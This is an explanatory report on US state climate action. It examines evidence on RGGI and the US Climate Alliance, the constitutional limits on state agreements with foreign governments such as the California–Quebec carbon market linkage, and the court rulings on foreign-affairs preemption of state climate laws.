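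Murray and Maniloff (2015), in *Why Have Greenhouse Emissions in RGGI States Declined?*, used a statistical model to separate the effect of the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) from those of the recession, cheaper gas and other environmental policies. They found that the region's emissions would have been 24 per cent higher without the programme, and that it accounted for about half of the fall after 2009. Fell and Maniloff (2018), in *Leakage in Regional Environmental Policy*, found that coal power fell inside the region while gas power rose in nearby states that had no emissions limit. Because the new gas plants were cleaner than the coal plants they replaced, emissions still fell overall, but by less than they fell within the region.

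These studies show that a binding state limit can work, but they do not test the effect of joining the Alliance, whose commitments are not binding. Testing that would require following states before and after they joined and comparing them with similar states that stayed out. It would also require accounting for clean energy laws, which new governors often sign in the same year they join the Alliance. The Alliance's comparison of members with non-members does not account for these laws.

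The coalitions may still have had effects that are hard to detect in emissions data. A small state with three people working on climate policy could gain a lot from the Alliance's staff funding and technical advice. Membership could matter most when Washington has abandoned its own target, by making it embarrassing for a governor to do the same. The benefit would then be a law that stayed in place, which would not appear in the data as a cut. These effects are plausible, but the Alliance's claim to have advanced more than 2,300 actions since 2017 is weak evidence for them, because the total includes policies that members might have adopted anyway.

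### Forecasts of what states, cities and companies could do

The coalitions' best-known claims about their impact came from models. *Fulfilling America's Pledge* (2018), a report by Bloomberg and Brown's analysts, estimated US emissions in 2025 in three cases. Existing policies and commitments, together with market trends, would bring emissions 17 per cent below 2005 levels. Ten additional strategies that states, cities and businesses could adopt quickly would increase the reduction to 21 per cent, and much broader participation would increase it to 24 per cent.

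Gaffney and King estimate that the national cut in emissions for 2025 was 18 per cent. The analysts' most cautious forecast, which required no new effort from the coalitions, was close to that figure. The match is partly luck, because the analysts could not have foreseen the pandemic or the Inflation Reduction Act, and a mild winter in 2025 would have changed the result. But even with the help of the Act, which the forecast did not include, the extra cuts that the coalitions hoped to inspire do not show up in the national total.

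*Fusing subnational with national climate action is central to decarbonization* (Hultman and colleagues, 2020) extended the work to 2030 by entering the commitments of states, cities and businesses into an integrated assessment model, which simulates the economy, the energy system and emissions together. Existing commitments alone would cut national emissions to 25 per cent below 2005 levels by 2030. The cut could reach 37 per cent if these groups did much more, and 49 per cent if the federal government then built on their work.

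The 2030 results are not in yet, but the country is behind on all three. National emissions fell 18 per cent between 2005 and 2025, and reaching even 25 per cent by 2030 would require cutting another seven percentage points in five years. Reaching 37 per cent would mean eliminating almost a quarter of current emissions in that time. Rhodium Group expects emissions to be 26 to 35 per cent below 2005 levels in 2035. The low end of that range is roughly the reduction Hultman and colleagues thought existing commitments could deliver by 2030.

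This does not mean that the model was wrong. It estimated how far emissions would fall if states, cities and companies kept their promises, not how likely they were to keep them. Treating the 25 per cent as a prediction requires assuming that thousands of voluntary commitments would survive elections, recessions and changes of chief executive.

The most hopeful path in the University of Maryland's *Pathways to 2035* cuts US emissions by up to 56 per cent by 2035. It assumes that the federal government resumes climate action after 2028, so the figure does not measure what states and cities can achieve on their own. Even with renewed federal help, the path falls short of the 61 to 66 per cent cut that the coalitions have adopted as their target for 2035.

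### Double counting, and the states outside

Forecasts that add up promises can count the same emissions cuts twice, so Hultman and colleagues tried to remove the overlaps between states, cities and companies before adding their commitments together. The Alliance's 24 per cent figure avoids this problem because it measures emissions from its members' territories. Double counting is most likely when a coalition lists its members' achievements one by one, as the Alliance does with its 2,300 actions.

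Reductions can also be double counted when governments claim credit for them. If a wind farm needed both a federal tax credit and a state mandate, each government can justifiably claim the whole reduction, but adding their claims counts it twice. The Alliance's reports acknowledge federal help, but its co-chairs' message presents the 24 per cent as the result of its states "standing together".

Alliance members produce too little of the country's emissions to meet the national target without larger cuts in other states. If members met their 2030 target of halving emissions from 2005 levels, while the cut in other states stayed at 16 per cent, the national cut would be about 30 per cent. The United States promised 50 per cent under the Paris Agreement.

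Coalitions can also help cut emissions outside the states that have made commitments. Emissions there are falling too, and coalition members can speed this up by creating a market for clean technology that makes it cheaper for everyone. America Is All In also has members in states whose governors have promised nothing. A city in Texas can cut its emissions without the governor's help, though how much it can do depends heavily on state law and its electricity supplier. The Environmental Defense Fund's *U.S. States Can Make Significant Impact on U.S. Emissions Despite Federal Headwinds* urges more states to put "firm, binding limits" on emissions. Murray and Maniloff's results support that advice, because the clearest evidence that state action reduced emissions comes from a programme that legally limited power companies' emissions. That programme began eight years before any governor joined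 the Alliance.

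## What may a state agree with a foreign government?

A US state can sign agreements with foreign governments on many subjects, as long as it stays free to change its own laws and to leave. Some agreements need the consent of Congress, but states usually avoid this requirement by making few enforceable promises. The federal government has rarely sued over such an agreement. It did sue over California's carbon market linkage with Quebec and lost in 2020, largely because either side could still withdraw.

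### Treaties, compacts and agreements

Article I bars states from making treaties, and Congress cannot authorise an exception. The Compact Clause allows a state to enter an "Agreement or Compact with another State, or with a foreign Power" if Congress consents. Whether a state may sign a document therefore depends largely on whether it is a treaty, an agreement that needs consent, or an arrangement that falls outside both clauses.

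The Constitution defines none of these words, and the framers left no record of what they meant by them. The U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the history in *United States Steel Corp. v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978). The framers may have had in mind the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, whose book circulated among members of the Continental Congress. Vattel used "treaty" for a long-term pact and "agreement" for one that the parties carry out in a single act, such as settling a boundary. By his definition, a promise to cooperate for many years looks like a treaty, even if its subject is modest.

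By 1833 Justice Joseph Story could no longer find a clear distinction between treaties and compacts, so he proposed his own. He thought treaties dealt with political matters, such as military alliances and transfers of sovereignty, while compacts dealt with things like boundaries and the convenience of neighbouring states. Later courts have mostly followed him, which has helped the states because few modern agreements resemble a military alliance.

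### How the courts narrowed the Compact Clause

The Supreme Court has heard only one case about a state's agreement with a foreign government, *Holmes v. Jennison* (1840). In 1839 Governor Silas Jennison of Vermont ordered a sheriff to hand George Holmes over to the authorities in Canada, where a grand jury had indicted him for murder. The United States had no extradition treaty with Britain at the time. In 1825 Secretary of State Henry Clay had told an earlier governor, who asked about two British soldiers held in a Vermont jail, that the president had no authority to surrender them. Holmes asked the Supreme Court to free him, but the justices split evenly and dismissed the case.

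Chief Justice Roger Taney still wrote an opinion, which three other U.S. Supreme Court justices joined. He believed that the framers wanted to "cut off all connection or communication" between states and foreign powers, so he read the word "agreement" to cover "every agreement, written or verbal, formal or informal". Vermont and Canada had signed nothing, but Taney thought an informal understanding was enough, and Canada could not have received Holmes without one. He also thought that only the national government had the power to decide whether to surrender fugitives to another country. Vermont's court then released Holmes because it concluded that most of the Supreme Court justices thought the governor had no power to hand him over.

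Taney's reading never won a majority. Under it, a state would need an act of Congress for almost any arrangement with a foreign government, including an exchange of firefighters.

The U.S. Supreme Court took a much narrower view in *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893). Virginia wanted to undo a boundary it had agreed with Tennessee ninety years earlier, and argued that the agreement was void because Congress had never approved it. Justice Stephen Field answered that the Compact Clause could not cover every agreement between states. He thought it would be absurd if two states had to ask Congress before they drained a malarial swamp on their border or worked together to keep out cholera. He concluded from the clause's purpose that it was aimed at combinations "tending to the increase of political power in the states" that might encroach on the supremacy of the United States.

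Field did not need this test to decide the case, because he found that Congress had consented to the boundary by using it for decades to draw judicial and electoral districts. The Supreme Court later acknowledged that he had misread Story, applying to compacts what Story had written about treaties. The Court still relied on the test in 1976 to uphold a boundary agreement between New Hampshire and Maine.

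*U.S. Steel* was a harder case, because it involved a permanent organisation. By 1972, 21 states had joined the Multistate Tax Compact, which created a commission to audit companies that operated in several states and to recommend common tax rules. Members of Congress had introduced several bills to approve the compact, but none had passed. United States Steel and other companies facing audits sued. By seven votes to two, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the compact. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that the question was whether it increased the states' power in relation to the national government, and that a potential increase would be enough. He found none, for three reasons:

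- The members could do nothing under the compact that they could not have done alone.
- The commission held no sovereign power, because each state could reject its rules.
- Each state could leave whenever it liked. Four had left since the lawsuit began.

Justice Byron White objected that this left the Compact Clause with almost no effect. If the clause means anything, he argued, there must be some things a state may do alone but may not agree with other states to do. Powell replied that states acting together might well lobby Congress more effectively, but Congress would keep all its powers to overrule them. White's objection applies to foreign agreements too, because under Powell's test a state can put into an agreement nearly anything it could have enacted by itself.

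In *Northeast Bancorp v. Board of Governors* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court considered what counts as a compact. Massachusetts and Connecticut had passed similar laws that let banks from other New England states buy local ones, provided that those states offered the same in return. Opponents argued that the two states had formed a compact, without Congress's approval, to exclude banks from outside New England. The justices doubted that this was a compact, because several "classic indicia of a compact" were missing. The states had set up no joint body. Neither law depended on action by the other state, and each state could repeal its own law. Most importantly, neither law required other states to copy the New England restriction. Even if there had been a compact, a federal banking law allowed states to pass such laws, so they could not threaten federal supremacy.

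A court applying these cases asks whether the arrangement has the usual signs of a compact and, if so, whether it increases state power and reduces federal power. The Congressional Research Service (2022) identifies four signs from *Northeast Bancorp*. Three matter most for foreign agreements: a joint body, action by one side that depends on action by the other, and limits on a state's ability to change or repeal its laws.

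### Does a test made for neighbours fit foreign governments?

Field, Powell and the justices in *Northeast Bancorp* all dealt with agreements between American states. Powell described Field's rule as the right balance for agreements "among States". Murthy points out in *California's Cap-and-Trade Agreement with Quebec* that the Supreme Court has not ruled on a state's agreement with a foreign government since 1840.

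There are good historical reasons to treat foreign agreements more strictly than those between states. Under the Articles of Confederation, which governed the country before the Constitution, a state needed Congress's consent for any agreement with a foreign government, but only for treaties, alliances and confederations with other states. The Heritage Foundation's *Compact Clause* argues that the clause still covers a broad range of formal and informal agreements with foreign countries, though it admits that practice does not always follow this reading. The risks also differ, because Congress can legislate for both Oregon and Washington if they make an agreement that harms the rest of the country, but it cannot legislate for a foreign government such as Quebec's.

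Duncan Hollis, a law professor at Temple University, counted more than 340 agreements that 41 states made with foreign powers between 1955 and 2008, according to Murthy. *Unpacking the Compact Clause* (Hollis 2009) makes the fullest case for treating such agreements differently from agreements between states. It argues that Congress can decide for itself which foreign agreements need its approval, and need not use the test that courts devised for interstate agreements. On this view, Congress could pass a law listing the subjects on which states must seek its approval first.

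*The Elusive Foreign Compact* recounts an earlier dispute, in February 2001, when Senator Byron Dorgan of North Dakota complained to the State Department about an MOU that Missouri had signed with the Canadian province of Manitoba. Hollis looked to Congress and not the president because he thought the executive branch was badly placed to police such documents. In a summary for the law blog Opinio Juris (*The Elusive Foreign Compact*, 2009), he argued that the executive lacked the capacity to control what states did and would be interpreting a power that the Constitution gives to Congress. Congress has not taken up the job either, and it has never set up a system for states to report their foreign agreements, so nobody knows exactly how many there are.

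The case for using the same test rests mainly on the wording. The Compact Clause uses one phrase, "Agreement or Compact", for deals with other states and with foreign governments, and it would be odd to read it narrowly for one and literally for the other. Powell also thought Taney's opinion was consistent with Field's test, because Taney had stressed that extradition was an exclusively federal power, which meant Vermont had done something no state could do alone.

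Lower courts have leaned the same way. North Dakota's supreme court applied Field's test in 1917 to a drainage agreement with Manitoba, and a California appeals court used the *Northeast Bancorp* signs in 1989 when it upheld a programme for returning children to Mexico. A 2001 State Department memorandum suggested that the Supreme Court would probably do the same. Murthy, who wrote in defence of California, reports that most experts agree, and warns that a stricter rule would cast doubt on hundreds of existing agreements on subjects from tourism to traffic.

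Hills (2021) goes further and argues that courts should not enforce the Compact Clause at all. In the 1780s John Jay feared that the states would break up into rival confederations, each allied to a foreign power, and Hills thinks that danger has gone. His history is persuasive about that danger, but less helpful about the smaller, more modern risk that a state might weaken the president's position in a negotiation.

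Current practice favours the states, but the question is still open. Justices who give great weight to the founding period could find support for a stricter rule in Taney's opinion and the Articles of Confederation.

### How the linkage with Quebec works

California's carbon market is the most important test so far, because its agreement with Quebec covers much more than exchanging information. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) sets an annual emissions budget, which shrinks over time, and issues allowances to match. Companies receive some allowances directly and buy others at auction or from each other, and they can save spare ones for later years.

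Suppose a refinery in California needs 100,000 allowances and has only 80,000. Under the linkage, it can buy the other 20,000 from a factory in Quebec that has found a cheaper way to cut its emissions, and CARB will accept them. California's emissions may then exceed the state's budget, but the total for California and Quebec stays within their combined budgets, and more of the cuts happen where they cost least. The larger market also makes it easier for companies to find a buyer or seller.

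California and Quebec linked their cap-and-trade programmes mainly through their own laws. California's legislature requires the governor to make four findings about a partner's programme before CARB can link to it. CARB asked for those findings in February 2013, and Governor Jerry Brown made them in April. That September, California and Quebec signed an agreement on how they intended to work together, and the linkage began on 1 January 2014 under a CARB regulation. This arrangement matters legally because Quebec allowances are valid in California under a California regulation, which CARB can amend.

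In their 2013 agreement to link their carbon markets, California and Quebec promised to consult each other regularly and to give notice of changes to their programmes. A new agreement on mostly the same terms replaced it in September 2017, when Ontario joined. It created a committee with one member from each government to resolve differences that might endanger the link. A government that wanted to leave would "endeavor" to give 12 months' notice, while ending the whole agreement required every government's written consent. But it also recognised each government's "sovereign right and authority" to change or repeal its own programme, and did not commit any of them to pass new laws.

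California and Quebec use a shared contractor, Western Climate Initiative, Inc., to run their joint auctions and the computer system that tracks allowances. The non-profit company grew out of a 2007 partnership of western states and Canadian provinces. Each participating government has two voting seats on its board. California paid it about $3.8 million for 2012 and 2013. The company cannot fine anyone or decide whether California will accept Quebec's allowances, and a California statute bars it from making policy. By early 2020, California and Quebec had held 21 joint auctions, which had earned California about $12 billion.

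### The ruling of March 2020

The Trump administration sued in October 2019. In *United States v. California*, Judge William Shubb of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled for the state on 12 March 2020 on both the Constitution's ban on state treaties and the Compact Clause. California also won on the government's foreign-policy claim in a separate ruling that July.

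The government's strongest support for its treaty argument was the Supreme Court's remark in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that Massachusetts "cannot negotiate an emissions treaty with China or India". Shubb gave the remark little weight. The justices made it while explaining why a state could sue the Environmental Protection Agency. No treaty was at issue, and their opinion did not discuss Article I.

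He then compared the agreement with Story's examples of treaties. It was not a military alliance, and neither side had given up any sovereignty. They had not formed a common government either, since each had its own targets. Quebec aimed to cut emissions to 20 per cent below their 1990 level by 2020, while California aimed only to return to that level. The agreement did bring trading benefits, but they were much narrower than the general commercial privileges in the 1778 treaty between the United States and France.

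On the Compact Clause, Shubb applied the test for agreements between states. He noted that the Supreme Court had never done so for a foreign agreement, but other courts had, and both sides relied on the State Department's 2001 memorandum. He took four signs of a compact in turn:

- **Dependence on the other side's action.** The agreement did not oblige either government to pass any law. California's programme could run without Quebec's.
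- **A regional limit.** The agreement allowed governments from anywhere to join, if the existing members agreed.
- **A joint body.** Western Climate Initiative, Inc. was a joint organisation, but it had no power to regulate. Shubb contrasted it with a north-western energy council that had real authority to make policy, which a federal appeals court had treated as a sign of a compact in 1986.
- **No freedom to change or leave.** California had amended its rules more than five times since 2013 without consulting Quebec, and Ontario had already left without giving notice.

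The government argued that so much money depended on the linkage that neither side could leave in practice. Shubb accepted that leaving might be expensive but held that only the legal freedom to leave mattered. He also found that the agreement gave California no new power that reduced the national government's, because a state can already regulate air pollution within its borders.

In the Clean Air Act, Congress agreed in advance that states could negotiate pollution agreements with each other, but it did not mention foreign governments. The government also argued that this omission amounted to a prohibition. Shubb replied that an agreement outside the Compact Clause needs no consent, and that failing to approve something in advance is different from banning it.

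The ruling is weakest on regional limits. Both bank laws in *Northeast Bancorp* had a regional limit, but the Supreme Court found that neither required other states to copy it. The comparable question for California was whether it made Quebec match its own restrictions. To some extent it did, because CARB could link only with a programme whose enforcement goals were at least as strict as California's. California would probably have won anyway, because the condition applied to the linkage and not to California's own cap, and the New England laws had also demanded something in return from other states.

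California told the judge that the Supreme Court had struck down only one agreement under either clause, the one that created the Confederacy. Legal Planet's *Court Rejects Trump Administration’s Cap-and-Trade Lawsuit Against California* reports this argument, and its author represented a group of law professors on California's side. That record suggests the justices have been reluctant to use these clauses, though they have also had few chances to apply them to foreign agreements.

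No higher court reviewed Shubb's reasoning. The Trump administration appealed, but the government dropped the case after Biden took office, and the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal on 22 April 2021 (order cited in Ku 2025, *The State Treaty Clause*). Other judges may find the ruling persuasive but do not have to follow it.

### Promises drafted to stay within the law

Most state agreements with foreign governments are worded far more cautiously than the one with Quebec. On 16 February 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom and the British energy secretary, Ed Miliband, signed a memorandum in London on climate and clean technology. The UK Government's *UK–California memorandum of understanding* (2026) covers offshore wind, carbon markets, methane, low-carbon fuels and many other subjects, including artificial intelligence research. The text avoids the signs of a compact so thoroughly that its drafters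 very probably consulted the case law.

The memorandum is a "voluntary initiative" that "does not create any legally binding rights or obligations", and neither side can enforce it in any forum. It also avoids treaty language, calling the two governments "Participants" instead of parties and using "will" instead of "shall".

Under the next sentence, the commitments are "not conditioned upon reciprocal actions by the other Participant". If Britain abandoned its work on methane, the memorandum would give California no right to stop its own in response, but California would not need one, because each side keeps "full discretion" over how it carries out its commitments. The wording on reciprocity closely follows the question in *Northeast Bancorp* about whether one state's action depended on another's.

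Either government can end the memorandum at any time by writing to the other, and it need only "endeavor" to give 30 days' notice. Otherwise the memorandum lasts five years. Both governments must agree to change the text, but neither is bound to keep the existing terms, since either can leave.

Britain's energy department and California's environmental agency act as contact points and are to draw up an action plan. No joint body has power over either government. Each government pays its own costs, its staff answer only to it, and all the work depends on the money and people available. The two governments discuss any disagreement about what the text means.

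The rest of California's agreement with Britain is a plan to hold policy discussions, run joint events and cooperate on research. These activities can be useful, especially to officials designing similar programmes, but commitments to them would be hard to breach. California has promised Britain much less than it has promised Quebec, although Britain is plainly a "foreign Power" and Murthy notes that the law on agreements with a foreign province is less certain.

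The disclaimers protect a state well under Field's test, since a document that binds nobody can hardly enlarge state power. They would protect it less under Taney's, because he thought that even an unwritten understanding was an agreement and that letting the answer depend on formality would evade the Constitution. Powell quoted that passage with approval in *U.S. Steel*, so a label alone will not protect an arrangement that has real effects on federal power. A Heritage Foundation essay suggests that few of these documents have been challenged partly because the executive branch has encouraged them. A president who objected to them could change that.

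California has made other, similar agreements. It signed one with Denmark on technology and climate in August 2025, and Newsom signed a memorandum with Portugal at COP31 in Antalya in November 2026. On a larger scale, California and the German state of Baden-Württemberg launched the Under2 Coalition for subnational governments in 2015. Members originally aimed to cut their emissions by 80 to 95 per cent from 1990 levels by 2050, or to below two tonnes a person. The founding memorandum states that it is neither a contract nor a treaty. Members that miss their targets face only criticism, as in the U.S. Climate Alliance.

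### Joining an international health network

States have also joined part of an international organisation that the federal government left. The United States withdrew from the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, on 22 January 2026. A state cannot take its place, because full membership is for countries. But a state health department can join the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network, which the WHO coordinates and whose partners include public health agencies, laboratories and aid groups. The network shares information about outbreaks and sends experts to help contain them. California was the first state to join, within days of the federal exit, and Illinois followed soon afterwards.

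Taking part in the network gives a state early news of outbreaks abroad, which helps its hospitals and laboratories prepare. It does not give the state a vote in the World Health Assembly, where member countries set the organisation's policy and budget, or make it responsible for the dues that the United States used to pay. The legal risk looks small, because an organisation of countries may not be a "foreign Power" under the Compact Clause, and the state gives up no authority over its health policy.

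The health network suits states better than the Paris Agreement in one way. A health department benefits from shared information immediately, and its partners lose little if it later leaves, whereas an emissions promise is most useful if others can rely on it for decades.

### The price of staying lawful

The features that keep an agreement lawful also give a foreign partner reasons to doubt it. Britain cannot sue California for ignoring the memorandum, and it might get only a month's warning if the state pulled out. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successors will decide what happens for most of the five years. In the Quebec case, California had promised to consult Quebec but repeatedly changed its rules without doing so, and this even helped it win in court. A state that kept such a promise by always waiting for its partner's approval would have had a weaker defence.

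States can still make an agreement hard to leave without making it illegal to leave. In the Quebec linkage, the important obligations are in California's own statutes and regulations, which bind companies and which a governor cannot simply ignore. Companies have bought allowances they expect to use, and the state relies on auction revenue. Because Shubb held that the practical difficulty of leaving does not make an agreement a compact, a state can deepen these ties without losing its legal defence, at least if other courts agree with him. This probably makes linkage the strongest commitment a state can offer abroad without asking Congress. However, it works only where the two sides have something to trade, and emission allowances are an unusually good example.

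A state that wants a legally binding agreement can ask Congress for consent. In 2005, eight Great Lakes states signed an agreement with Ontario and Quebec on managing the lakes' water and, on the same day, a compact among themselves. Congress approved only the compact, according to Murthy. Congressional consent turns such a compact into federal law, so the states have firm obligations to each other. The agreement with the provinces is looser, because its members can reject its rules or leave with a year's notice.

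Seeking congressional consent is much less promising after a federal withdrawal. Congress normally consents by passing legislation, which the president can veto. A state wanting to bind itself to an agreement the president had just abandoned would therefore usually need either that president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

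## When does federal foreign policy override state law?

Federal foreign policy can override a state law in two situations. In conflict preemption, the law conflicts with a definite federal policy, such as one that Congress has enacted or the president has agreed on with another country. In field preemption, the state is in effect running its own foreign policy, and courts can strike down its law even if there is no federal policy on the subject. California's carbon market survived both tests in 2020. New York's law charging fossil fuel companies for their worldwide emissions failed in 2026, partly because of field preemption. Neither ruling depended on the president's decision to leave a climate agreement.

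Judges infer both rules from the Constitution, which states neither. They rely on the Supremacy Clause, which puts federal law above state law, and on the clauses that give the president and Congress power over treaties, ambassadors and war.

### How the Supreme Court built the two tests

The field rule comes from *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968). An Oregon resident had died without a will, leaving heirs in East Germany. Oregon law let foreigners inherit only if their country let Americans inherit on equal terms and would not confiscate the money. Otherwise the state kept it. To apply this law, probate judges had to decide how Communist governments treated private property and whether to believe their diplomats. Justice William Douglas called this "an intrusion by the State into the field of foreign affairs", and the Supreme Court ruled for the heirs.

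Douglas relied on the "great potential for disruption" of Oregon's law and did not require the heirs to show that it conflicted with a treaty or statute. The federal government had told the Court that the law did not unduly interfere with its foreign relations. Justice John Harlan agreed that the heirs should win, but would have relied on a 1923 treaty with Germany and avoided the constitutional question. The Supreme Court has not struck down another state law on Douglas's ground alone, though lower courts have.

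In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state agencies from buying from companies that did business in Burma. Massachusetts had passed the law in 1996 because of the military government's human rights record. Three months later, Congress passed its own sanctions and let the president adjust them as Burma's behaviour changed. Although the state and Congress had the same goal, the president could not offer Burma's rulers full access to the American economy in return for reforms if Massachusetts kept its restrictions regardless of what he agreed.

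The justices had evidence of this problem. Allies had complained to Washington, the European Union and Japan had brought complaints at the World Trade Organization, and American officials consistently said the law made their diplomacy harder. But the Court based its decision on the act of Congress, so *Crosby* is strictly a case of statutory preemption. The justices did not say whether a president could have overridden the boycott without such an act.

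They came closer to that question in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). Insurers had never paid out on life insurance policies that many Jewish families in Europe had bought before the Second World War. A 1999 California law required insurers in the state to disclose every policy that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, or lose their licences. President Bill Clinton instead signed an executive agreement with Germany in 2000, under which the German government and German companies would pay 10 billion marks into a compensation fund and insurance claims would go through a voluntary process.

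The agreement did not mention state disclosure laws, and Congress had not approved it. The Supreme Court still found a clear conflict, by five votes to four, because California was using coercion where the president had chosen persuasion. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected that the majority was piecing together a policy from officials' statements. She would have struck down the law only if the president had spoken clearly on the issue.

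Justice David Souter, who wrote for the majority, suggested in a footnote how the two tests might fit together. Field preemption might apply when a state takes a position on foreign policy with "no serious claim to be addressing a traditional state responsibility". When a state is doing something states ordinarily do, such as regulating insurance, a court should look for a conflict and consider how strong the state's interest is.

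*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) showed that a president's instructions do not always override state law. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder. The police had never told him that a treaty gave him the right to contact his consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to reconsider the cases of 51 Mexicans, including his, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. The Texas courts refused because Medellín had raised his treaty claim too late under state rules.

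The Supreme Court sided with Texas, which executed Medellín that August. Chief Justice John Roberts called the president's reasons "plainly compelling" and accepted that international law required the country to comply. But Congress had not made such rulings enforceable in American courts, and Roberts held that the president could not do so alone. He distinguished *Garamendi* because presidents had long settled Americans' claims against foreign countries with Congress's knowledge, but had no such history of ordering states to reopen criminal cases.

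A statute is the strongest federal basis for overriding state law. An executive agreement can also override it, at least in an area where presidents have long made such agreements. A president's statement or memorandum is much weaker, although courts may use it to interpret a statute or an agreement.

### The Ninth Circuit looks for a law's real purpose

Many ordinary state laws affect foreigners, so after *Zschernig* lower courts had to decide which ones intrude on the federal government's power over foreign affairs. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, developed a test in *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung* (2012).

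In 2000, California passed a law giving victims of the Armenian Genocide and their heirs until 2010 to sue over unpaid insurance policies. Vazken Movsesian and other heirs sued German insurers. States normally regulate insurance, but the judges focused on the law's purpose rather than its subject. The law helped only a particular group of people with particular policies, and by passing it, California took a political position on events in the Ottoman Empire. The judges struck the law down without deciding whether it conflicted with an express federal policy.

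Under the Ninth Circuit's test, a challenger must prove both that the state has no serious claim to be addressing a traditional state responsibility and that its law intrudes on the federal government's power over foreign affairs. An incidental or indirect effect abroad does not count as intrusion. A state's law can therefore survive even if the court rejects the state's claim to be addressing a traditional responsibility, as California's did in its dispute over Quebec.

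### California wins on conflict

In March 2020, Judge William Shubb of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that California's carbon market agreement with Quebec was neither a treaty nor a compact. He decided the federal government's remaining claim in a *Memorandum and Order* (2020) filed on 17 July.

The federal government wanted to challenge California's whole climate law, but Shubb limited the case to the agreement with Quebec, the law's linkage provisions, and the contract with the company that runs the shared market. He then considered three possible sources of a federal policy that California might have violated.

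The oldest policy the government cited was the Global Climate Protection Act of 1987. The government compared it to the Burma sanctions in *Crosby*, but the act did little more than order a report and set out general aims, such as working towards international agreements. Shubb quoted another court's description of it as "mere platitudes". The 1992 climate convention did not help the government either, because its purpose was to stabilise greenhouse gases at the lowest possible cost, and a carbon market serves the same purpose.

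The government's remaining argument relied on the president's announcement that he was leaving the Paris Agreement. It argued that California was helping Canada meet its target under an agreement that the United States had rejected. Article 6 of the agreement lets countries trade emissions cuts and count them towards their targets, so Canada might count cuts made in California. But Shubb pointed out that only parties to the agreement can authorise such trades. California and Quebec were not parties, and the United States would also stop being one that November, long before Canada's 2030 target fell due. Withdrawal thus undermined the government's argument, because only the federal government could have approved a transfer on the American side.

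The government also argued that California weakened its negotiating position. Trump had said he would leave the Paris Agreement and negotiate a better deal, and other countries might feel less pressure to bargain with him if a state was already cooperating with a foreign government. Shubb replied that the government had named no policy, "either on the record or in development", that California contradicted. He reasoned that a plan to negotiate is a way of reaching a policy, not the policy itself. He relied on a 2007 decision by another judge in the same court, who had rejected an argument by car dealers and manufacturers that California's car emissions rules interfered with President George W. Bush's plan to seek agreements with other countries.

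This distinction matters beyond carbon markets. If a promise to seek a better deal could override state laws, a president could suspend them indefinitely by announcing talks and never holding them.

### California half loses on field preemption

The federal government lost its challenge to California's cap-and-trade agreement with Quebec, but Judge Shubb accepted half of its field preemption claim. Legal Planet's *Trump Administration’s Court Challenge to California-Quebec Cap-and-Trade Agreement Again Rejected* (2020) nonetheless calls the government's arguments "meritless".

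He agreed that California may regulate pollution within its borders, but found that it had gone beyond its traditional responsibilities by creating an international carbon market. The legislature had written that it wanted to "exercise a global leadership role" and encourage other countries to act, and it had told regulators to help develop international programmes. He saw lower costs for California's companies as a side benefit. He compared the market to two California laws that the Ninth Circuit had struck down, the insurance law in *Movsesian* and a law that let the heirs of Holocaust victims sue museums anywhere over looted art. He added that a carbon market with other American states would probably have passed this part of the test.

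California kept its market because the government could not prove the other half of the claim, that the state had intruded on federal power. The government again relied on *Crosby*, and Shubb gave three reasons why the two cases differed:

- **Support from Congress.** Congress had given the president power over sanctions on Burma. It had given him no comparable power over climate negotiations, so his authority was weaker.
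- **Scope.** Massachusetts had restricted trade with a whole country. California had an agreement with one province, similar to hundreds of others between states and Canadian provinces.
- **Evidence.** The government in *Crosby* could point to protests by allies and formal trade complaints. In the Quebec case it produced no comparable evidence.

Shubb called the lack of evidence the "most critical" difference. The government had suggested that other countries might negotiate with California instead of Washington. He thought this was "a distinct possibility", but the government had not shown that it had happened or would happen. He also noted that the federal government had described California's programme as "complementary" to its own policies in 2014 and began calling it an intrusion only in 2019.

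### Why a higher court might differ

The Biden administration dropped the appeal, so the Ninth Circuit never reviewed this reasoning. It could have gone wrong for California in several ways.

The most serious problem is *Zschernig*. Justice Douglas struck down Oregon's law because of the trouble it might cause, even though federal officials had told him it was causing none. Judge Shubb quoted Douglas's phrase about potential disruption but rejected "hypothetical or speculative fears". A judge who took *Zschernig* literally could decide that an international carbon market has more potential to disrupt diplomacy than a rule about East German heirs. Since Shubb had already decided the question of purpose against California, that would be enough for the federal government to win.

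The federal government could also return to court with better evidence. In the litigation over New York's law, it filed a declaration from Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau that the law "directly conflicts with" American foreign policy. A complaint from a foreign government would be more persuasive, because the administration can easily get a declaration from one of its own officials. Canada is unlikely to complain about a market that one of its own provinces chose to join.

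A higher court might, however, view California's purpose more favourably. One state's emissions cuts do little for the climate unless others follow, so legislatures pass nearly all state climate laws in the hope of setting an example. Judges who treat that hope as foreign policy would penalise legislatures for writing it down. The looted art law also applied to museums outside California, whereas the state's carbon rules bind companies that emit or sell fuel or electricity in the state. The more favourable view seems better, because the link with Quebec changes how those companies may comply but not whom California regulates.

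### The 2025 order and the lawsuits that followed

Trump returned to the subject in April 2025 with an executive order, "Protecting American Energy From State Overreach". He told the attorney general to identify state climate and energy laws that might be illegal and to stop their enforcement. The order singled out new laws in New York and Vermont. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the Justice Department sued both states, along with Hawaii and Michigan, and said the suits carried out the president's instructions.

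In 2024, New York and Vermont passed "climate superfund" laws, modelled on a federal law that makes polluters pay to clean up toxic waste sites. New York wanted $75 billion over 25 years from companies responsible for more than a billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions between 2000 and 2024, according to the law firm Jones Day's *Federal Court Holds New York’s Climate Superfund Law Preempted by CAA* (2026). Each company would pay in proportion to its emissions, wherever in the world they had occurred. A company responsible for 4 per cent of the total would owe $3 billion, or $120 million a year. The state would spend the money on protection against floods, heat and other effects of climate change.

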